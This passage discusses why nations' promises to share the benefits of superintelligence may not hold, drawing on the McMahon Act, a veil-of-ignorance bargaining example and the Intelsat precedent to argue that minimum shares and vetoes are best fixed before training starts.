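Britain shared its atomic research with the United States during the Second World War, and Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing to continue full cooperation afterwards. In 1946, once the bomb existed, Congress passed the McMahon Act, which cut Britain off from American atomic research. Britain then built its own bomb at great expense. Bostrom adds that even a treaty ratified by the Senate gives limited protection, because American courts will follow a later law that contradicts it.

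Parties that promise to share AI would face the same temptation, so it matters when they make the promise. Suppose ten countries each have an equal chance of building superintelligence first. The winner will end up with 91 units of wealth and the others with 1 each. If they agree beforehand to share equally, each gets 10. Each could expect the same average without a deal, but the deal removes the 90% chance of ending up with 1, so nearly everyone would take it. After one country has won, it would give up 81 units by keeping the promise and gain nothing by signing a new one.

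Bostrom and colleagues make this argument using the philosopher John Rawls's idea of a *veil of ignorance*, behind which people choose rules without knowing their own place in society. The veil is thin today because everyone knows which countries are ahead. A country with a 70% chance of winning could expect 64 units without a deal, so it would refuse an equal split. It might still accept 55 units to avoid the 30% chance of getting almost nothing. Forethought's proposal of 52% for the United States is roughly this bargain.

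The allies' bargaining power is also temporary. The Netherlands and Japan can threaten to withhold equipment only while American chip production depends on them. Forethought notes that they could lose this leverage if the United States develops its own industry, or once it has enough chips to build AGI.

The United States had about 60% of the votes in Intelsat in 1964, and its partners accepted poor terms because it promised to renegotiate. It kept the promise, and the agreement that took effect in 1973 capped its share at 40%. But everyone had expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. The lead in AI might grow instead, and Forethought leaves open whether anyone could enforce an agreement against a member that had become dominant.

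Its later draft treaty nevertheless copies Intelsat's approach. The members would have until five years after building AGI, or until 2045 if that came sooner, to settle the permanent terms. By then the veil would be gone, and the other members might have lost their bargaining power. It would be safer to fix the minimum shares, the vetoes and the control of the keys before training starts, and leave the rest for later.
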